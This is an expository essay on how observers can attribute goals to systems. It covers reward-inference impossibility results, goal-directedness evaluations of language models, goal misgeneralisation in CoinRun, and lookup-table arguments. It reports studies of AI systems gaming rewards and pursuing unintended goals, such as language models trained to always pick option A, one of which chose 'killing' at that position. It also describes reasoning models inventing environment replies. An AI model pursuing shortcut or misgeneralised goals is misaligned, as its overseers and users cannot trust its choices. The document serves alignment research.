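Every limit makes the explanation longer. If every explanation uses the same base model, Rogers would leave out its length and count only the goal and the departures from perfect rationality. An agent that makes the best possible use of its information has no departures to count, but if a player of liar's dice thinks a rare roll is less likely because one has just occurred, the observer has to state this bias.

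The lengths below are rough illustrations. They assume a language that already has terms for positions, traps and berries.

| Limit | What the observer must specify | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Examines at most N positions per move | Which of 32 powers of two N is | 5 bits |
| Misjudges the chance of escape | A probability to the nearest per cent | 7 bits |
| Confuses two kinds of berry | Which pair among 20 kinds | 8 bits |
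| Has an unrelated false belief about each of 1,000 situations | One yes-or-no mistake per situation | 1,000 bits |

Attributing a limitation to a system can shorten the total description if the limitation takes few bits to state. Suppose an observer records 200 occasions on which wasps either visit a source of food or pass it by, and predictions based on the sugar goal are wrong on 40 of them, all involving traps. With an error rate of 20%, correcting the mistakes takes about 144 bits. A false belief about traps that takes 20 bits to state and removes all 40 errors shortens the total by about 124 bits. Inventing a separate excuse for each failure saves nothing, because specifying which 40 occasions need one also takes about 144 bits.

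Unless longer explanations are penalised, the repair can account for any behaviour. Rogers conjectures that an observer can explain any behaviour almost perfectly by making one part of the explanation complicated enough. The observer can keep the goal simple and complicate the agent's world model, its limits on knowledge or its limits on reasoning, or can assume an agent without limits and complicate the goal. Shah's construction for the twitching robot covers the last case. The conjecture remains unproved for world models and limits on knowledge.

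Limits on reasoning raise a further difficulty, because nothing in the formalism requires the method that the observer ascribes to the agent to be connected to its supposed goal. If she says that Shallow Green chooses whichever move leaves it with the most pieces, she can predict its moves without mentioning winning. Rogers took this difficulty from the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

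In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that an observer knows a person's whole policy and the environment, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer wants to divide the policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's actual policy.

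Any reward function can fit an agent's behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. The table gives five such pairs for a weak chess player, all of which predict the same moves.

| Planner | Reward | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward, with a weak player's usual errors | R: winning is good | He wants to win and plays badly |
| Reverses the reward, then plans as above | −R: winning is bad | He wants to lose and consistently works against it |
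| Ignores the reward and makes his actual moves | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move he makes, 0 for any other | He wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move he makes, 0 for any other | He always does what he likes least |

Preferring the simplest pair might seem to solve the problem, since "he wants to win and plays badly" sounds much simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, it has no such advantage. Anyone who has a pair that fits can produce the policy π by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra program. So for every pair that fits,

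K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.

Anyone who has the policy can also build each of the last three pairs in the table with a short program. For instance, the planner that ignores the reward simply returns π. Therefore

K(each of these pairs) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

This holds for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the simplest, so the last three pairs are all within a small constant of the minimum length. The second pair differs from the first only by two minus signs, so it is almost exactly as long. The constants again depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short.

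Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably much longer than the minimum, because it contains information that the policy doesn't. It has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person really wants, for example how much an irrelevant number in someone's mind changes what they will pay for wine or chocolate. People disagree about such judgements across cultures, and even with themselves. If the simplest pair takes 5,000 bits, the constants add 50 and the sensible pair takes 5,500, a prior based on length favours each of the last three pairs over the sensible one by at least 2⁴⁵⁰ to 1.

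Counting computing time as well doesn't help, since a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that an observer could divide the situations into two groups and use a different trivial pair of planner and reward for each.

The pair with a reward of 0 is effectively a mechanical explanation, so the result adds to the problem that the invariance theorem causes for a definition based only on description length. The result also matters for designing machines that serve people by inferring what they want from their behaviour. Whatever such a machine does, some reward function fits the people's behaviour but ranks the machine's actions poorly. Under that reward function, the machine falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest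 shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

### Assumptions about the agent

The theorem lets the observer choose any planner, but Dennett's procedure starts from a rational agent, and a rational agent that wanted to lose at chess would not play like a weak player who wants to win. Rogers's way of counting has a similar effect. If perfect rationality adds nothing to the length and every departure from it adds something, a planner that reverses the reward is slightly longer than one that doesn't. But the observer could not have learned a preference for the shorter planner from any behaviour, so she must already have had it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a preference a normative assumption. They conclude that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and how irrational they are.

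Inverse reinforcement learning methods usually model people as rational apart from random errors, as in the Boltzmann formula. This model fails when somebody makes the same mistake repeatedly. If Stich's chocolate eater buys a bar every week, an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that he prefers having both chocolate and hives to having neither.

Some researchers therefore build particular biases into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Another approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors and then adjusts it to fit the systematic ones. Both can work when the assumptions are roughly right, but a person with a bias the model doesn't include will still seem to want something he doesn't.

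Looking inside the agent can also provide an assumption. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same choice through different algorithms, one using the cards and the other using Bob's behaviour. Reading the goal from the algorithm requires knowing that a variable labelled as Bob's behaviour really represents it.

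Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed in an early 2020 demonstration that a modest assumption about planning can be enough in practice to infer a goal from a failed plan. Their program models an agent as planning a limited way ahead, acting, and then planning again. Such an agent will sometimes reach a dead end. Suppose someone uses her only key on the nearest door and then finds that the gem she wants is behind another. A perfectly rational agent that could see the whole layout would never do this if it wanted that gem, so the mistake would rule the goal out. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead is fairly likely to make the mistake, so the gem remains a plausible goal. The program succeeded in some cases, but it chose from a small set of goals that the researchers had supplied.

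### Measuring language models against their own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid inferring the goal by giving it to the model in the prompt. They then ask how far the model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]).

Here E[R] is the model's average result, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R_c] is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

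Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and always picking the tallest two gives 17.5. If the model averages 16.5 cm but could have averaged 17.3, it achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2.3 cm improvement over random picking, so its score is 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65. Another model that also averages 16.5 scores 1 if it measures the blocks so badly that it could not have done better. The score reflects how well a model pursues the goal relative to what it is able to achieve.

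Everitt and colleagues set four tasks in a text-based world of blocks:

- **Information gathering:** the model builds the tallest two-block tower from blocks that it can measure only inaccurately.
- **Cognitive effort:** it is told the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
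- **Combined task:** it does all this without being told the heights.

To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested it separately on the parts of these tasks, such as measuring a single block or listing possible arrangements. They then ran 10,000 simulations to work out how well a model with those abilities could do on the full task.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall on the tasks that required measuring may have been due to chance.

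The most common failing was measuring too little. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so measuring a 9 cm block and an 8.5 cm block once each gives the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block reduces this to about 11%. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built poor towers.

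The score differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built towers about as well as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building on its own but no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower. The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the information-gathering task, but they stayed far below what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities.

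The length of the conversations didn't fully explain the models' poor performance. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the same task themselves.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model was already careless when measuring a single block, the researchers would have underestimated its ability and overestimated its goal-directedness. All the tasks involved blocks. The researchers also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. They could not systematically test models designed to reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies.

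A low score also doesn't explain why a model took so few measurements. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly. It could then be pursuing two goals competently, one from the prompt and one from training. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because "it wants tall towers but is careless" and "it wants tall towers and short conversations" can predict the same number of measurements.

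*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* likewise warns that repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. Its experiments tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, could reach a goal square in fully visible mazes. The researchers avoided partly hidden mazes because even leading models backtracked needlessly in them, which was hard to interpret. In the visible mazes, the share of optimal moves fell steadily as the mazes grew and the walls became denser. This decline is consistent with a model that has the goal of reaching the square but finds some mazes harder than others.

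Some of the model's errors followed a pattern, however. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. An observer could say that the model has a slight desire for keys, or that it wants only to reach the goal and sometimes treats a key as something it will need. To help decide between these interpretations, researchers could test the model in a maze where picking up the key makes the goal impossible to reach, and tell it so in the prompt.

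## Whether a goal explanation holds in new situations

People can use a system's goal to predict what it will do in situations nobody has observed, so testing it in a new maze can reveal things that repeated runs in the old one can't. If somebody shuts a door in the maze, an observer who knows that a mouse wants cheese expects it to look for another way round. The observer couldn't predict this from a list of the mouse's past turns alone. Shah once characterised an agent as goal-directed if, for some goal, people can predict what it does in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He added that people usually know more about a real system than its goal, and can use this knowledge to predict it better.

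Dennett expected his improved thermostat to adapt to new surroundings because its rich senses would change its internal state to suit them. If that state stayed fixed, the device would work only in a very specific environment. He calls this close tie between device and environment a "two-way constraint of growing specificity". But rich senses guarantee only that the device can detect a change, and it may still respond in the wrong way.

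### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, which is quick and needs little thought but adjusts poorly when circumstances change. In their standard test, they make the reward worthless and check whether the behaviour continues. In a 1982 experiment, Christopher Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500. He then gave half of each group lithium chloride injections after they ate the pellets, which made them ill, until they refused to eat the pellets. The other rats had the same injections at unrelated times. He then put all the rats back at the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

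Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the others, but the aversion made little difference among rats that had earned 500. The lever had to be empty during the test. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat with no expectation about what pressing would bring could have learned to stop after tasting a few.

During training, "the rat wants the pellets" and "the rat presses whenever it is at the lever" predict the same behaviour, but only the first predicts that the rat will press less once it has an aversion to the pellets. The goal explanation therefore held for the rats with less training but not for those with more, even though an observer would have had five times as much evidence that the second group was working for pellets.

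This test is hard to run on a trained neural network because devaluing its reward requires further training, which may change other things too. Researchers usually move the reward instead.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

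They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have shown a capability failure instead.

The success rate alone can hide the failure, because the coin was often in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

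Suppose an observer starts with odds of 10 to 1 that an agent wants the coin rather than to reach the right-hand end, because the programmers rewarded the coin. Both goals predict the same behaviour in training, so the odds are still 10 to 1 after 100,000 levels. Suppose the coin is then moved, and that an agent that wanted the coin would get it in 95% of the new levels, while one that wanted the end would pick it up in passing in 55%. A miss is nine times as likely if the agent wants the end (45% against 5%), so two misses in a row bring the odds to about 8 to 1 against the coin.

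Moving the coin doesn't completely identify the other goal, which might have been to reach the wall or to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "move right". But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

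Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. It occurs when a system earns little of the intended reward but treating it as an agent still predicts its path better than treating it as a device. Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths they generated themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. When the goal moved and the path still led to its old location, the probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999. For a path that wandered at random unless it met a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. So a system can still look goal-directed after the observer's first guess about its goal has failed. They didn't apply the calculation to CoinRun, and they warn that it soon becomes intractable in large environments.

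### Which goal a system learns

An observer who prefers short explanations might have predicted the CoinRun result, because "move right" is shorter than any description of a coin. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

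However, simplicity doesn't always favour one goal explanation over another. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally short in English, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. Colour was apparently easier for this network to use than shape, and an observer could hardly have predicted that from the length of the two phrases.

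More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in or near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across a fairly large region.

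*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. Suppose an agent that runs right scores 4 out of a possible 10 in a level where the coin is elsewhere, and 1 out of a possible 1 in a level that offers very little reward. Choosing the lowest-scoring level would pick the second, where the agent has nothing to learn. Choosing by regret picks the first, where running right is different from going to the coin. The method still needs levels with the coin elsewhere to choose from.

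### Language models that learned to choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced a similar failure in language models. They turned school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set and varied in position in the other. Both versions rewarded only correct answers. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

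After training with the correct answer in varied positions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of questions right and chose A 26% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept answering correctly after the same training, but the Llama result shows that size alone doesn't prevent a model from choosing A when it is wrong.

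Some models still worked out the right answer. One question asked how much more one juice box cost than another. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly calculated $2, which was option D, but answered A. Another language model, acting as judge, rated 66% of the Qwen model's test responses as having reasoning that supported the correct solution but a wrong final choice. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked only for the correct number in the reasoning.

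The preference for A also carried over to other subjects. In the most striking case, Mishra and colleagues asked the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B, which showed that it was responding to position rather than a preference for killing. After further training with varied positions, it still chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. These results come from a single prompt, and the training made the shortcut of choosing A unusually easy to learn.

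Mishra and colleagues describe their experiment as goal misgeneralisation, but the comparison with devices might not support this. "Always answer A" is about as simple as a device can be, so ascribing a goal of choosing A hardly improves the explanation. The behaviour looks more like the habit of the rats that had earned 500 pellets. The CoinRun agent is different because it gets round various obstacles on its way to the right, which a single fixed response would not achieve.

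### Changing what actions bring about

An experimenter can also change the effects of a system's actions. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, drawing on Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

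In the worked example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Experimenters can change either the ice or the usual place of the cheese.

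| Situation | Chance of cheese if it tries to go left | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right, slips one time in four | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese usually on the left, slips one time in four | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the right, slips three times in four | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to left in both changed situations. In the last one, it has to aim away from the cheese to reach it, so a mouse that heads towards cheese out of habit would go the wrong way.

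The experimenters then cut links to find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means to getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should also stop adjusting to where the cheese is, which would show that it had adjusted because its choice had consequences. The procedure uses these results to label the mouse's move as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility.

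The mouse has to be able to find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the squares repeatedly and keeping each change in place long enough for it to learn. If a change lasts for only one round, after the mouse has settled into its behaviour, the mouse has no chance to adapt. The test also has to treat the mouse's policy as the rule it follows within a round, which it can revise based on earlier rounds. A full rule for every possible history would already include what the mouse will do after the ice changes, so it would never change.

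### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooler. The thermostat keeps turning the device on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore meets the definition. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

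They draw the same distinction for networks trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies are usually fixed once training ends. If the left and right buttons in CoinRun were swapped, the finished network would presumably keep pressing the same buttons as before, while retraining would produce a network suited to the new controls. On their account, the training process is therefore an agent, but the finished network generally isn't. Even a network that collected coins wherever they lay wouldn't count as an agent if it couldn't adapt to the swapped buttons.

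Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are also usually fixed in use, but a model may change its moves if a user tells it that the controls are reversed. Kenton and colleagues say that humans are easy to test partly because experimenters can tell them about such changes. A language model that responded appropriately when told would seem to pass the test too, without being retrained.

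Counting the creation process can also yield the wrong goal. If researchers train a new CoinRun agent with coins in varied places, it learns to collect them. The training process therefore adapts to where the coin is, and the test would presumably identify the coin as its goal. But the agent already trained still runs to the right. By this definition, that agent has no goal unless its training is counted, in which case its goal is to collect coins. Neither answer helps predict what it will do in the new levels, which was the purpose of the intentional stance.

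*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) considers only the machine, not how it was created. It looks for a consistent way to interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything. That problem doesn't have to match the machine's real surroundings, so even a machine with no outputs can have "actions" under such an interpretation.

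### What the causal test requires

Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. The definition keeps two of Dennett's ideas, that agents respond to reasons and that they are rational. The proof that the procedure finds the right agents assumes that each agent maximises expected utility in every situation, which a weak chess player does not. But the definition drops the comparison between explanations, so it doesn't require measuring description length or choosing a set of rival mechanical explanations. Under the definition, a system either is or isn't an agent, whereas the intentional stance allows degrees.

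The newer definition also rejects systems that people predict very well by their goals, such as a chess program that would keep playing the same way if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game. For these reasons, it is better regarded as a replacement for the intentional stance than as a precise version of it. Its experiments are still useful to someone who keeps the older definition, because they test a goal explanation's prediction of how a system will respond when its actions have new effects.

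The observer has to choose the variables first, and her choice affects the result. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the observer leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. If she leaves out the blueprint instead, the thermometer becomes the decision. The procedure can also wrongly treat two agents as one, as it does when a person and a robot assistant have the same utility.

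The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse example has six: the move, the position, the cheese and a rule governing each of the three. If each variable had only two possible values, the basic procedure could require 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons, one for every ordered pair of variables and every setting of the other four. With ten ordinary variables and their ten rules, the figure is about 100 million. Each comparison also takes many rounds, because the system needs time to adapt. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster methods exist if the observer is willing to make further assumptions.

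Including the creation process for a finished network means retraining it under each change, which takes little compute for a small video game and a great deal for a large language model. Nobody can do this for an animal, since it would mean rerunning evolution. An observer who can't intervene has only the behaviour she happens to see, unless she looks inside the system to answer Shah's question of why its behaviour fits a goal at all.

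## Whether the inside of the system matters

According to Dennett, a system is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and voluminously, whatever is inside it. People may still look inside for other reasons, such as to repair it. Rajcic and Søgaard contrast this with the view, which they associate with Davidson, that a reason for acting is an internal state that causes the action. For Dennett, a reason is just the best explanation anyone could give of the action. The definition of goal-directedness follows Dennett, because the explanations it compares only have to account for what the system does.

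### Block's table of stored replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. He also thinks that an intelligent system needn't work like a human being. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds use quite different mechanisms from ours. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent, so only some internal differences can matter.

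He argues against the theory that intelligence in conversation is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This theory is harder to refute than similar theories of pain. A stoic can be in pain without showing it, and an actor can show pain he doesn't feel, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies. It stores a sensible reply for every point that a conversation of up to an hour could reach. At each turn, it finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply. It answers as an intelligent person would, but Block says it has no intelligence, so he concludes that internal processes must be relevant to whether a system is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the relevant thing is the nature of the machine's linguistic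 behaviour, not its processes.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Even for chess, if an opponent has thirty legal moves at each of forty turns, the table needs about 30⁴⁰, or 10⁵⁹, entries, and the Earth contains only around 10⁵⁰ atoms. In a reply quoted in notes on Podchaser, Block says that the machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists generally presented their theories as analyses of concepts. The notes include the objection that any such table must be finite, so we can always imagine a situation in which it would fail in a revealing way. For example, a table made for one hour has no reply for the sixty-first minute.

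The point that a lookup table would have to be larger than the Earth defends the definition of goal-directedness better than it defends a theory of what "intelligent" means. Alignment researchers want a definition that works for systems somebody could build, so they can tolerate a strange result for a table that size.

Small lookup tables are easy to build, however. Noughts and crosses has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of the board, and a program could store a best move for each. Another program could find the same moves by searching through the rest of the game. An opponent couldn't tell them apart, and the goal of not losing explains both equally well. If only behaviour counts, the two programs are equally goal-directed.

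Requiring the mechanical explanation to describe the actual mechanism would distinguish the two programs, but it would wrongly rank the table as more goal-directed than the searching program. Listing one of nine squares for every arrangement takes about 62,000 bits, while the searching program could be much shorter. The goal explanation would therefore have a larger advantage over the table's mechanism than over the searching program's.

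The difference between the two programs still matters in practice. If the programmers want a version of the game in which three in a row loses, they can change one line of the searching program and it will play the new game perfectly, but they may have to replace thousands of moves in the table. Neither program's policy contains this information, because a policy covers only the inputs a system might receive, and an edit to the system is not an input. Developers constantly retrain and modify AI systems, so this seems a stronger reason to look inside them than Block's intuition about intelligence.

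### Shah's objection

Block's argument concerns systems that behave alike in every possible situation, but an observer of a real system has seen only some of its behaviour and wants to know what it will do next. Shah thought the intentional stance explained the human concept of agency well but could not support arguments about AI risk.

Those arguments predict that an AI system will do something new once people deploy it, and that this will lead to human extinction. People typically explain this by saying that the system will be goal-directed and have the wrong goal. But if "goal-directed" only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, the definition doesn't explain why the stance works. Its past successes all come from situations in which nobody was facing extinction, and the definition gives no reason to expect it to still be right when it predicts extinction.

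Shah concluded that the arguments need another basis, such as details of how the systems work, extrapolations from trends, or an analysis of which solutions AI systems tend to learn. The CoinRun agent illustrates the problem. Its behaviour in training gave no reason to expect that assuming it wanted the coin would still predict what it did once the coin was moved.

A reply in the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* was that an observer can require a goal explanation to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar situations, as well as fit its past behaviour. To find such an explanation, she will want it to match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, so she will have to make assumptions about the system's architecture and what its training favours. On this view, which Shah agreed with, those assumptions explain why the stance works for a particular system, and the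 stance still defines what an agent is.

This agreement leaves the definition with a smaller role than some of its supporters wanted. Under the definition, showing that a future system is goal-directed requires showing that a goal will keep predicting its behaviour, but the definition provides no evidence for this.

### Ngo's case for looking inside

Ngo's proposal to define goals in terms of a system's own concepts requires some knowledge of its internal structure. In a discussion with a researcher who favoured a behavioural definition, he explained that he meant a more abstract description of what the system does internally, not its source code or the firing of individual neurons.

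Ngo's example was AlphaGo, which plays very good Go with or without its search. An observer could hardly tell from the moves whether it was using search, but Ngo thought that knowing this was very useful for predicting its play in positions nobody had seen. For instance, one might expect the network alone to be more likely than the full program to miss a winning sequence that depends on an unusual series of replies.

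The other researcher answered that people worry about a range of possible behaviours, so a definition should capture behaviour. After further discussion, he came to see Ngo's point as a claim about method: behaviour may be what matters, but extracting the relevant facts from behaviour alone is so difficult that observers will need assumptions about what goes on inside the system. He still thought that a lot could be learned from behaviour, but he now considered the question much less settled.

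Understood this way, Ngo's argument fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result that knowing someone's complete policy isn't enough to separate what they want from how they plan. The argument is also compatible with a behavioural definition of goal-directedness, just as a doctor can define a fever by body temperature and still need a blood test to predict how it will develop.

### Internal states as beliefs

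Looking inside a system doesn't by itself settle what it believes or wants. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) worked out when an observer may treat a machine's internal states as beliefs. The observer needs a model of how some hidden part of the world changes and what inputs it produces, and an interpretation map that assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden part. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

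One of their examples stores only the difference between the counts of two inputs. Suppose such a counter goes up by 1 when a coin lands heads and down by 1 when it lands tails. An observer assumes that the coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and that these are equally likely at first. Each head then doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. She can therefore interpret the number d on the counter as the belief that these odds are 2ᵈ to 1. At d = 3 the odds are 8 to 1. Another head takes the counter to 4, which stands for 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

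But she could have assumed that the coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four. Each head then triples the odds, so the same 3 on the counter stands for 27 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and inspecting the counter further could not favour either one. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine could, such as its designer's intention or what evolution selected for.

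*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* adds goals to this scheme. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives rewards that depend on the hidden state and on its actions. To count as solving one, a machine must have internal states that consistently represent beliefs about the hidden state, and in each internal state it must take the action that maximises expected reward given the belief it represents. The observer already knows how the machine works and asks whether beliefs and a goal fit its workings. Under Dennett's test, she would instead ask whether the interpretation improves her predictions.

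The goal isn't unique either. Suppose the counter bets on heads when it shows a positive number and on tails when it shows a negative one. These are the best bets both for a machine that wants to win and believes its sensor's reports, and for one that wants to lose and believes its sensor swaps heads and tails. At d = 3, the second machine thinks the coin probably favours tails, so it bets on heads. Its beliefs follow Bayes' rule just as well as the first machine's, so even full knowledge of the internal states is compatible with two opposite goals.

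Consistency still excludes some interpretations. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to find out about the world, but many machines have only that one. A machine with finitely many states can have a more substantial interpretation only if some transitions are impossible. If a counter could jump from any number to any other after every toss, its number couldn't stand for a belief about the coin.

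The method also requires a system to update exactly by Bayes' rule and act optimally, so it excludes a weak chess player who wants to win. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* adopts these conditions for precision and doesn't claim that they describe living organisms realistically.

### A model in every thermostat

A much older claim is that successful control requires a model of what is being controlled. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only some good regulators. They prove a different version, that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs. These beliefs specify what is possible without assigning probabilities.

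A thermostat shows how the beliefs arise. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the boiler is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the boiler off when it reads 22 degrees and on when it reads 20. Once this cycle is running, the room is at 20 or 21 whenever the boiler is on, and at 21 or 22 whenever it is off. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. With the boiler on, that belief implies that the next reading will be 21 or 22. If the reading is 22, the thermostat switches to "off", which stands for a belief that includes 22. If the reading is 21, it stays in "on", which doesn't record whether the reading was 20 or 21. The theorem allows this because a belief may become vaguer as long as it doesn't exclude the truth.

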